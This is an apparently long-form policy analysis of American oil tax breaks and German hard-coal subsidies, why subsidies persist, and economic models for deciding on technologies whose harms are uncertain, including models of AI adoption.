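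A single rule on foreign taxes accounts for $31.4 billion of the five-year total from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. An American company can subtract foreign income tax from its American tax bill, dollar for dollar. A royalty for oil is an ordinary business cost, so a $100 royalty should save the company only $21 in tax at the 21 per cent corporate rate. If the company can treat the royalty as an income tax, it saves up to $100. Neither the Treasury nor the Joint Committee on Taxation lists this rule as a tax expenditure, although presidents have proposed changing it. Without it, the total falls to about $20 billion.

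Two smaller items are credits that companies can claim only when oil is cheap. The Treasury estimates that they are worth $4.2 billion together, but the Joint Committee on Taxation expects each to cost less than $250 million over the five years because it assumes companies will rarely qualify.

The two old tax breaks now cost $1.1 billion a year, far less than they used to. That is about 23 cents for each of the roughly 5 billion barrels that American wells produce annually, even if all of the benefit goes to oil rather than gas. The average from 1950 to 1977 was 68 cents a barrel in 1977 dollars, or more than $3 in today's money. Lower corporate tax rates and the limits on percentage depletion explain much of the fall.

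### Why subsidies are hard to end

Segerson and colleagues argue that subsidies last because a few people gain a lot from them while everyone else loses a little. The 2025 change to the minimum tax, for example, costs about $43 million a year, or roughly 30 cents per American household, which gives households little reason to oppose it. If 20 companies shared the money equally, each would gain more than $2 million a year. ConocoPhillips and two smaller oil companies lobbied for the change, according to Accounting Today's *Oil industry gets $1B tax tweak in GOP's Senate bill*.

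People also tend to mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it, which economists call loss aversion. Segerson and colleagues suggest that this makes recipients fight harder to keep a subsidy. Loss aversion probably explains the behaviour of households and farmers better than that of oil companies, whose accountants calculate what a tax break is worth.

Ending a subsidy can also raise prices. Mass protests followed Ecuador's plan to end fuel subsidies in 2019, and German farmers later protested against losing a tax break on diesel. Opposition to higher prices explains why fuel price caps last. But removing the main American tax breaks would add only a cent or two to a gallon of petrol, so percentage depletion more likely survives because its beneficiaries lobby for it.

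Roads and buildings create a different kind of lock-in. Gregory Unruh, a management scholar, coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 for the way fossil fuel technologies and the institutions around them develop together and keep out alternatives. American highways are a clear example because they encouraged people to move to suburbs where they needed cars. A family in such a suburb cannot easily move or switch to a bus when petrol prices rise, so it has good reason to oppose the increase.

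A power station can also outlast the subsidy that helped to build it. Suppose a new coal plant must earn 7 cents per unit of electricity, 4 to repay construction and 3 for fuel and staff. If electricity sells for 6 cents, nobody will build the plant without a subsidy of at least 1 cent. But once the plant exists, the construction money is spent, and running it is worthwhile at any price above 3 cents. Ending the subsidy therefore stops new plants but does not close the old one.

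Subsidies do not always become locked in, however. In 2025 Congress ended most of the clean energy subsidies it had created in 2022, including tax credits for electric cars that were supposed to last ten years. Those subsidies also had rich beneficiaries, but they had existed for only three years and had few supporters in the party that controlled Congress.

Segerson and colleagues recommend putting an end date, or sunset clause, in a subsidy from the start. A government can also phase the subsidy out on a schedule, or stop paying it when the product reaches a certain share of the market. An end date forces supporters to win a vote to keep the subsidy, whereas a permanent tax break continues until it is repealed, and 41 senators can often block repeal. Legislatures can still keep extending a temporary subsidy or make it permanent. In 2025, Congress made permanent a once-temporary tax rule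 that lets all businesses deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

### The case for keeping the tax breaks

The oil industry's defenders object to calling the drilling deduction a subsidy, because every business deducts its costs. This argument is stronger than it was in 1950, because drilling wages now get much less special treatment. A manufacturer can deduct the whole price of a $1 million machine in the first year, and the 2025 law restored a similar deduction for research done in the United States. Taxpayers for Common Sense replies that research deductions are meant for uncertain new technology, whereas oil companies can deduct the cost of routine wells. The argument does not work for percentage depletion, which lets an owner keep deducting after recovering the whole investment.

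*Reagan's Tax Revolution*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Reagan years, argued that the oil industry was in fact heavily taxed. It pointed to a special tax for cleaning up hazardous waste and to excise taxes on petrol and diesel. The fuel taxes are weak evidence, because drivers pay much of them and most of the money is spent on roads.

The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz has strengthened the case for energy security. A country that produces more oil at home depends less on foreign suppliers, though its motorists still pay prices that follow the world market. But the tax breaks add little to this security if Metcalf is right that ending them would reduce American output by only 4 to 5 per cent. American wells produced about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, close to a record. The TPI Centre adds that subsidies for fuel users can make a country less secure by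 giving them less reason to switch away from imported oil.

Job losses are a more serious concern, though mostly in a few states. Metcalf's estimate that companies would drill 9 per cent fewer oil wells implies that some drilling crews would lose their work. Keeping a national tax break for ever is an expensive way to protect those jobs, but those states' senators can reasonably ask what would replace it.

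### German hard coal

West Germany began protecting its hard coal industry in 1958, when cheap oil and imported coal were taking away customers. The industry then employed about 600,000 people, and governments wanted to save jobs in the Ruhr and Saar regions and keep a domestic source of energy. From the mid-1970s, electricity users paid a surcharge called the *Kohlepfennig*, or coal penny, so that power companies could afford German coal. After the Constitutional Court ruled against the surcharge in 1994, the government funded the support more directly from the federal budget.

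By the mid-2000s German hard coal cost more than twice as much as imported coal. The government was spending around €2.5 billion a year on an industry with about 33,000 workers, or roughly €75,000 per job. In 2007 the federal government, the mining states, the mining company RAG and the miners' union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018. The agreement included a 2012 review that might have saved the industry. Parliament cancelled the review in 2011, after the European Union had agreed to allow aid for closing mines only until the end of 2018.

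RAG promised no compulsory redundancies. It moved younger miners to the remaining pits or helped them find other work. Underground workers aged 50 or over could leave with a state allowance for up to five years, until their miners' pension began. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

The support had lasted 60 years and cost well over €100 billion, and estimates that adjust for inflation and include more kinds of aid are much higher. In some ways it was easier to end than the American tax breaks, because its cost appeared in electricity bills and then in the budget, the industry was shrinking anyway, and European rules set a limit. The long notice and the payments to miners also mattered, because they gave the union a reason to accept the closure.

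Climate change was not the main reason for closing the mines. The closures did little by themselves to reduce emissions, because German power stations kept burning hard coal, which they now imported.

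## Theories of deciding before the harm is known

Germany took 60 years to stop subsidising hard coal, partly because so many people had come to depend on the mines. A government first considering support for a technology can still easily change its mind, but it may not know what harm the technology will do. Economists began to analyse this kind of choice formally in the 1970s, after Congress had written the oil tax breaks and paid for most of the Interstates. Their methods help to judge whether a government acted reasonably on what it knew, but only if somebody had at least thought of the harm.

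### The value of waiting

Suppose a government is considering a project that would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that it will also do 50 of harm in the second. If the government builds the project and can never undo it, the expected value is:

building now = 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

A conventional cost-benefit analysis would recommend building, because 5 is better than nothing. But suppose scientists will find out during the first period whether the project is harmful, even if nobody builds it. A government that waits loses the first 10, and then builds only if the project turns out to be safe:

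waiting = 0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is therefore better, even for a government that does not mind taking risks. Economists call the gain from waiting, here 7 − 5 = 2, quasi-option value, or just option value. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

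Waiting has this value only if the government learns something in the meantime. If the truth emerges only through use, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Building at that point would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the government would not build, and waiting would be worth 0. Building at once would be better, with an expected value of 5.

The answer also depends on the chance of harm. If it is below 25 per cent, building at once is better than waiting. Between 25 and 40 per cent, building is worthwhile on average but waiting is better, and above 40 per cent building loses money on average. Nobody in 1925 could have said whether the chance that leaded petrol would harm the public was 20 per cent or 30, so the calculation is more useful for showing what officials should have tried to find out than what they should have decided.

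There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Option value justified some extra conservation there, but it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as whether to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people valued being able to wait a year and learn more before committing at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part.

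A government can also reduce the possible harm. If filters cut it from 50 to 40, building irrevocably is worth 8, which is more than waiting. The government can also choose a project that leaves other choices open. *Information Gains of the Policy Maker* (Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, 2000) compares a motorway, which it treats as irreversible, with a rail project that lets the government postpone the motorway decision.

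### Building with a way out

Now suppose the government can close the project after the first period if it proves harmful, at an exit cost *K*. It gets 10 in the first period. In the second, it has a 70 per cent chance of another 10 and a 30 per cent chance of having to pay *K*:

building with a way out = 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × *K* = 17 − 0.3*K*

| Exit cost | Value of building | Better choice if waiting is worth 7 |
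|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Build |
| 10 | 14 | Build |
| 30 | 8 | Build |
| 35 | 6.5 | Wait |
| 40 or more | 5 | Wait |

Building is better than waiting as long as the exit cost is below about 33. If the exit cost is above 40, the government would keep the project open even after learning that it was harmful, because keeping it open loses only 40 (50 of harm less 10 of benefit). A government can therefore be locked in to a harmful project without any lobbying, because closing it has become too expensive.

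The example favours building, because the government discovers the harm before it happens. But children had been breathing lead for half a century before researchers showed that small amounts lowered IQ. If half the harm happens before anyone recognises it, the value of building falls to 9.5 − 0.3*K*, and building is better than waiting only if the exit cost is below about 8.

Exit costs also tend to rise over time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody can foresee why it might need to change. By the time its harms are clear, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the example, the exit cost might be 10 when the project opens and 35 when the harm becomes clear, and the government should base its decision on the 35. Collingridge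 doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and he advised governments to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply later.

By that standard, the Interstates needed more caution than leaded petrol. Refiners could stop adding lead, and most cars of 1925 would have run without it, but moving the suburbs that grew up around the Interstates would be expensive. But Collingridge's dilemma does not excuse every late response. British officials received a clear warning about diesel exhaust while most drivers were still buying petrol cars and changing course would have been cheap.

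### Money sunk in prevention

Spending to prevent harm can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to remove sulphur cannot get its money back if the sulphur turns out to be harmless. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) treats permanent damage to the environment as a reason to act early, and money sunk in prevention as a reason to wait for better information.

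*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example that shows how close the balance can be. A policy would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will know whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The pollutant breaks down at 2 per cent a year, and the government discounts the future at 4 per cent.

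Acting now would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, for a net gain of $500 million, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government would do better to wait ten years and act only if the damage proves high. Waiting would save $1.33 billion in expected policy costs and add $1.24 billion in expected damage, so its expected net benefit is $87 million higher than that of acting now.

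| Breakdown of the pollutant | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| 0.5% a year | Act now | About $330 million |

The last row applies Pindyck's formula to a rate he gives as the usual estimate for greenhouse gases. The dollar figures are invented, so they do not show that governments should have acted on carbon dioxide at any particular date, but they illustrate why a long-lasting pollutant deserves earlier action than one that disappears within days, such as sulphur dioxide.

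More uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. If the damage might be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. After waiting ten years, the government still adopts the policy if the damage is $40 a ton, but avoids its $2 billion cost if the damage is $0.

This result assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution. Pindyck warns that environmental damage may instead be barely noticeable up to some unknown threshold and then become catastrophic. If pollution crosses that threshold while the government waits, acting in the tenth year may be too late. But Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often influence the best policy more than irreversible damage does.

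The prospect of better science does not always favour early action either. A government that expects to know more soon can put off sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, but waiting exposes it to a larger risk in the meantime. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find that this risk outweighs the benefit of waiting, and so favours early action, only under what they call quite restrictive but plausible conditions. In one common model of preferences, people must be willing to accept an even chance of doubling or halving what they can spend. Economists usually assume that people are more cautious than that, and if so, expecting better science is a reason to do less now.

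The argument about sunk prevention costs is much weaker when applied to refusing a new subsidy. A factory forced to buy equipment can't easily recover the money, but a legislature that declines to create a tax break spends nothing and can create it next year. In the meantime, the country loses the subsidy's benefits, and that loss could be serious in a war or a depression. For a subsidised road, the sunk cost comes from building it, so both that cost and the possibility of irreversible harm favour caution.

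### The precautionary principle

Governments rarely have the numbers for such calculations, and many have adopted a general rule instead. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed to in 1992, says they should apply a precautionary approach. Under this approach, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

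This rule is fairly mild. It does not require a government to ban anything, and the words "cost-effective" allow it to weigh costs. But in 1926 the rule would have made it hard to justify dropping the publicly funded research on leaded petrol that the surgeon general's committee had requested, since research was cheap and the possible damage was serious.

Stronger versions of the principle require the people who create a risk to prove that it is acceptable, as Yandell Henderson proposed for leaded petrol. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including inaction, creates risks. Taken literally, the rule would forbid both the activity and its regulation. For instance, a ban on new American coal plants in 1940 would have spared people the smoke but delayed electricity for some families, and electricity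 also protected babies' health.

Sunstein's objection is weaker when one choice is clearly easier to reverse than the other. A city that delays a motorway by five years suffers five more years of traffic jams, but it can still build the road. If it builds at once, it may never get back the neighbourhood it demolished. Officials who compare the risks on both sides can tell which choice the precautionary principle favours, but they are then doing an option-value calculation, even if a rough one.

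### Adopting a technology slowly

A government can choose a level of adoption between none and full. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. They wrote with artificial intelligence in mind, but their model could describe any technology used throughout the economy, including the petrol engine.

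In the model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may or may not be a disaster, meaning a discovery that the new technology does serious harm. If it comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one. A sector should switch when:

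gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

Here *μ* is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the danger would become apparent, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a belief of 20 per cent, a rate of 5 per cent a year and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck. Multiplying these gives 0.005, so at first a sector should switch only if a year's gain is more than 0.5 per cent of the loss it would suffer if stuck. After 40 years without a disaster, the belief has fallen to about 3 per cent and the gain need only exceed 0.08 per cent of the loss.

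They assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Belief in danger | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
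| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

In the model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If a technology improves faster, its adoption should start slightly sooner but take longer overall. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so faster improvement also makes the possible harm grow faster. And when the benefits will keep growing for a long time, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

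The 40 and 60 years are only illustrative, because they depend on values that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman chose these values and acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about them. The model also leaves out ways of making the technology safer, which could justify faster adoption.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the expected harm to other people. If it cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it could bar the riskiest sectors from using the technology until a fixed date. A subsidy instead speeds up adoption that may already be too fast. The size of this effect depends on the subsidy, and the American oil tax breaks probably had little effect on how fast people adopted cars.

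### Learning that requires use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same speed no matter how many sectors use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replies that some harms appear only after many people have adopted a technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology.

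If the technology does its harm from the first period, a project with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 50 per period is normally worth trying only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. But suppose that full use reveals the truth and the government can then stop at no cost. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period loses 5 on average and the second gains 7, so adopting the technology is worth 2. The highest acceptable chance of harm rises to 33 per cent. (Gans's draft prints a formula that would give 50 per cent, but his own derivation gives 33.)

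The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best speed of adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. A technology "looks worthwhile" if its benefit exceeds its expected harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile; otherwise faster, if the danger is not too likely |
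| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

The history of car exhaust partly supports Gans. The air in Los Angeles began to sting people's eyes only after the city had a great many cars, and until then chemists had little reason to test how light affects petrol vapour. Researchers could link fine particles with early death only after people in several cities had been exposed to them for years. But Arrhenius calculated the warming from carbon dioxide before there was a car industry, and doctors already knew lead was a poison.

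Reversibility matters at least as much. Gans's case for speed is strongest where a government can stop at once and the damage then ends. Lead and carbon dioxide continue to do harm after emissions end, because lead settles in soil and its effects on a child's brain last for life, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

People also learn nothing about harm from using a product unless somebody is looking for it. Both models count each year without observed harm as evidence of safety, which is correct only if someone would probably have noticed the harm. If the initial chance of harm is 30 per cent, finding nothing reduces it to 4 per cent when investigators have a 90 per cent chance of spotting any harm, but only to 28 per cent when they have a 10 per cent chance. For decades, Americans learned very little from burning leaded petrol because the industry paid for most of the research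 and laboratories could not measure small amounts of lead.

Writers on AI policy draw opposite lessons from this history. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites public roads, traffic lights and driving licences as a precedent for a partnership between government and the AI industry. It also praises the American agencies that later set safety and emissions standards for cars, but those standards came roughly half a century after the first regular federal road grants, so the precedent shows how late safeguards can come. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses fossil fuels and tobacco to warn that demanding too much proof lets an industry delay regulation. It accepts that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but argues that it is a reason to introduce rules that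 produce evidence, such as outside risk assessments and incident reports. This argument depends less on the historical analogy than it may seem, because reporting rules impose little burden even if the feared harm never appears. The analogy is also selective, since fossil fuels and tobacco are famous because the warnings about them were right.

### Harms nobody has imagined

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes. A harm nobody has thought of is not on the list, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In the first example, building would then be worth 20 and waiting 10, so the calculation would favour building even if the project were disastrous. The Rio rule has the same limitation, because it applies only once someone has identified a threat.

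Waiting does not help much either. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. In the late 1920s a team led by Thomas Midgley, who had also worked on leaded petrol, developed chlorofluorocarbons to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. If a government had waited ten years to approve them, it still would not have known about the damage to the ozone layer, and families would have lived with the poisonous gases for another decade.

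A government could add "something unforeseen" to its list of possible outcomes and give it a probability. But it would have to do the same for every alternative, including the present technology. This might count against a technology that spreads very quickly or leaves long-lasting waste, since any mistake would be larger and harder to correct. Otherwise, the unknown harms of the different options may cancel out.

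Governments can take some precautions before anyone has identified the harm. One is to monitor health and the environment widely, not just for suspected dangers. Researchers in Yokkaichi could trace the city's asthma because insurers already kept records of who had seen a doctor. Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements became valuable partly because he had started before most people saw a need for them. Governments can also store samples of air, soil and blood, so that later scientists can test them for things nobody can yet measure.

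Monitoring is useful only if the government can act on what it finds. In the example, building irrevocably is worth 5. If the exit cost is 10, discovering the harm in time raises this to 14, so monitoring would be worth up to 9. If the exit cost is 40, the discovery adds nothing because the government would keep the project anyway.

Independent research is another general precaution. Scientists who can choose their own questions may find harms that neither the industry nor the government thought to ask about. Congress could have funded such research with a tiny share of the subsidies.

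Small trials limit the damage, but they work only if they can reveal the harm. Suppose the government irrevocably builds a tenth of the project first. If this reliably shows whether the project is harmful, the trial is worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. But if a tenth of the project has only a tenth of the chance of revealing the harm, the government learns too little to justify building the rest, and the trial is worth only 0.5.

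Trials are suited to detecting harms that appear quickly and locally. The official 1925 study of leaded petrol could not have detected a small loss of IQ in children, because it tested only men. A trial in one city could not reveal the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate.

Expiry dates would have made Congress reconsider its subsidies as it learned more about their harms. If it had given percentage depletion a ten-year limit in 1926, supporters would have had to win new votes in 1936, 1946, 1956 and 1966. By 1956, Haagen-Smit had explained smog, and by 1966 the president's advisers had reported on carbon dioxide. Congress might well have renewed the allowance each time. An expiry date can also make companies reluctant to invest, or lead them to demand more generous support while the subsidy lasts. But if they invest less because they expect a subsidy to end, ending it will also cost less.

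Keeping alternatives in use also helps. Gans cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons steered the industry away from designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He recommends that governments fund research on approaches the market is neglecting, because otherwise there may be nothing to switch to when a harm appears. In 1925 the most obvious alternative to lead was alcohol. A modest programme to develop alcohol blends would not have required proof that lead was dangerous, and it would have made lead easier to give up if proof came.
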